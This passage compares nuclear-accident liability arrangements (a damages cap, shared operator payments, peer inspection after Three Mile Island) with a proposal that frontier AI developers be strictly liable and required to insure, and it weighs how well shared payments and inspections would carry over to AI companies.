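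The cap weakens operators' incentive to prevent accidents, because an operator pays the same whether an accident causes $20 billion or $100 billion in damage. The shared payments may strengthen that incentive, since each operator can lose money when another is careless. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded an institute that inspects and rates one another's plants, and its ratings affect what they pay for insurance. But they also feared that another accident would lead regulators to shut down the whole industry, so the Act alone doesn't explain why they founded it.

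Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that developers of frontier AI models be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit, that nobody else be liable, and that the developers be required to insure. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would have a reason to study disasters before they happened. But even a deployer that had switched off the safeguards would owe the victims nothing.

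The shared payments would be harder to copy. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so each would have to promise far more than a reactor operator does. If five companies had to supply $16 billion, each would owe $3.2 billion. The companies would also have to let competitors' inspectors examine their models and test environments, which they guard much more closely than power companies guard the design of a reactor.
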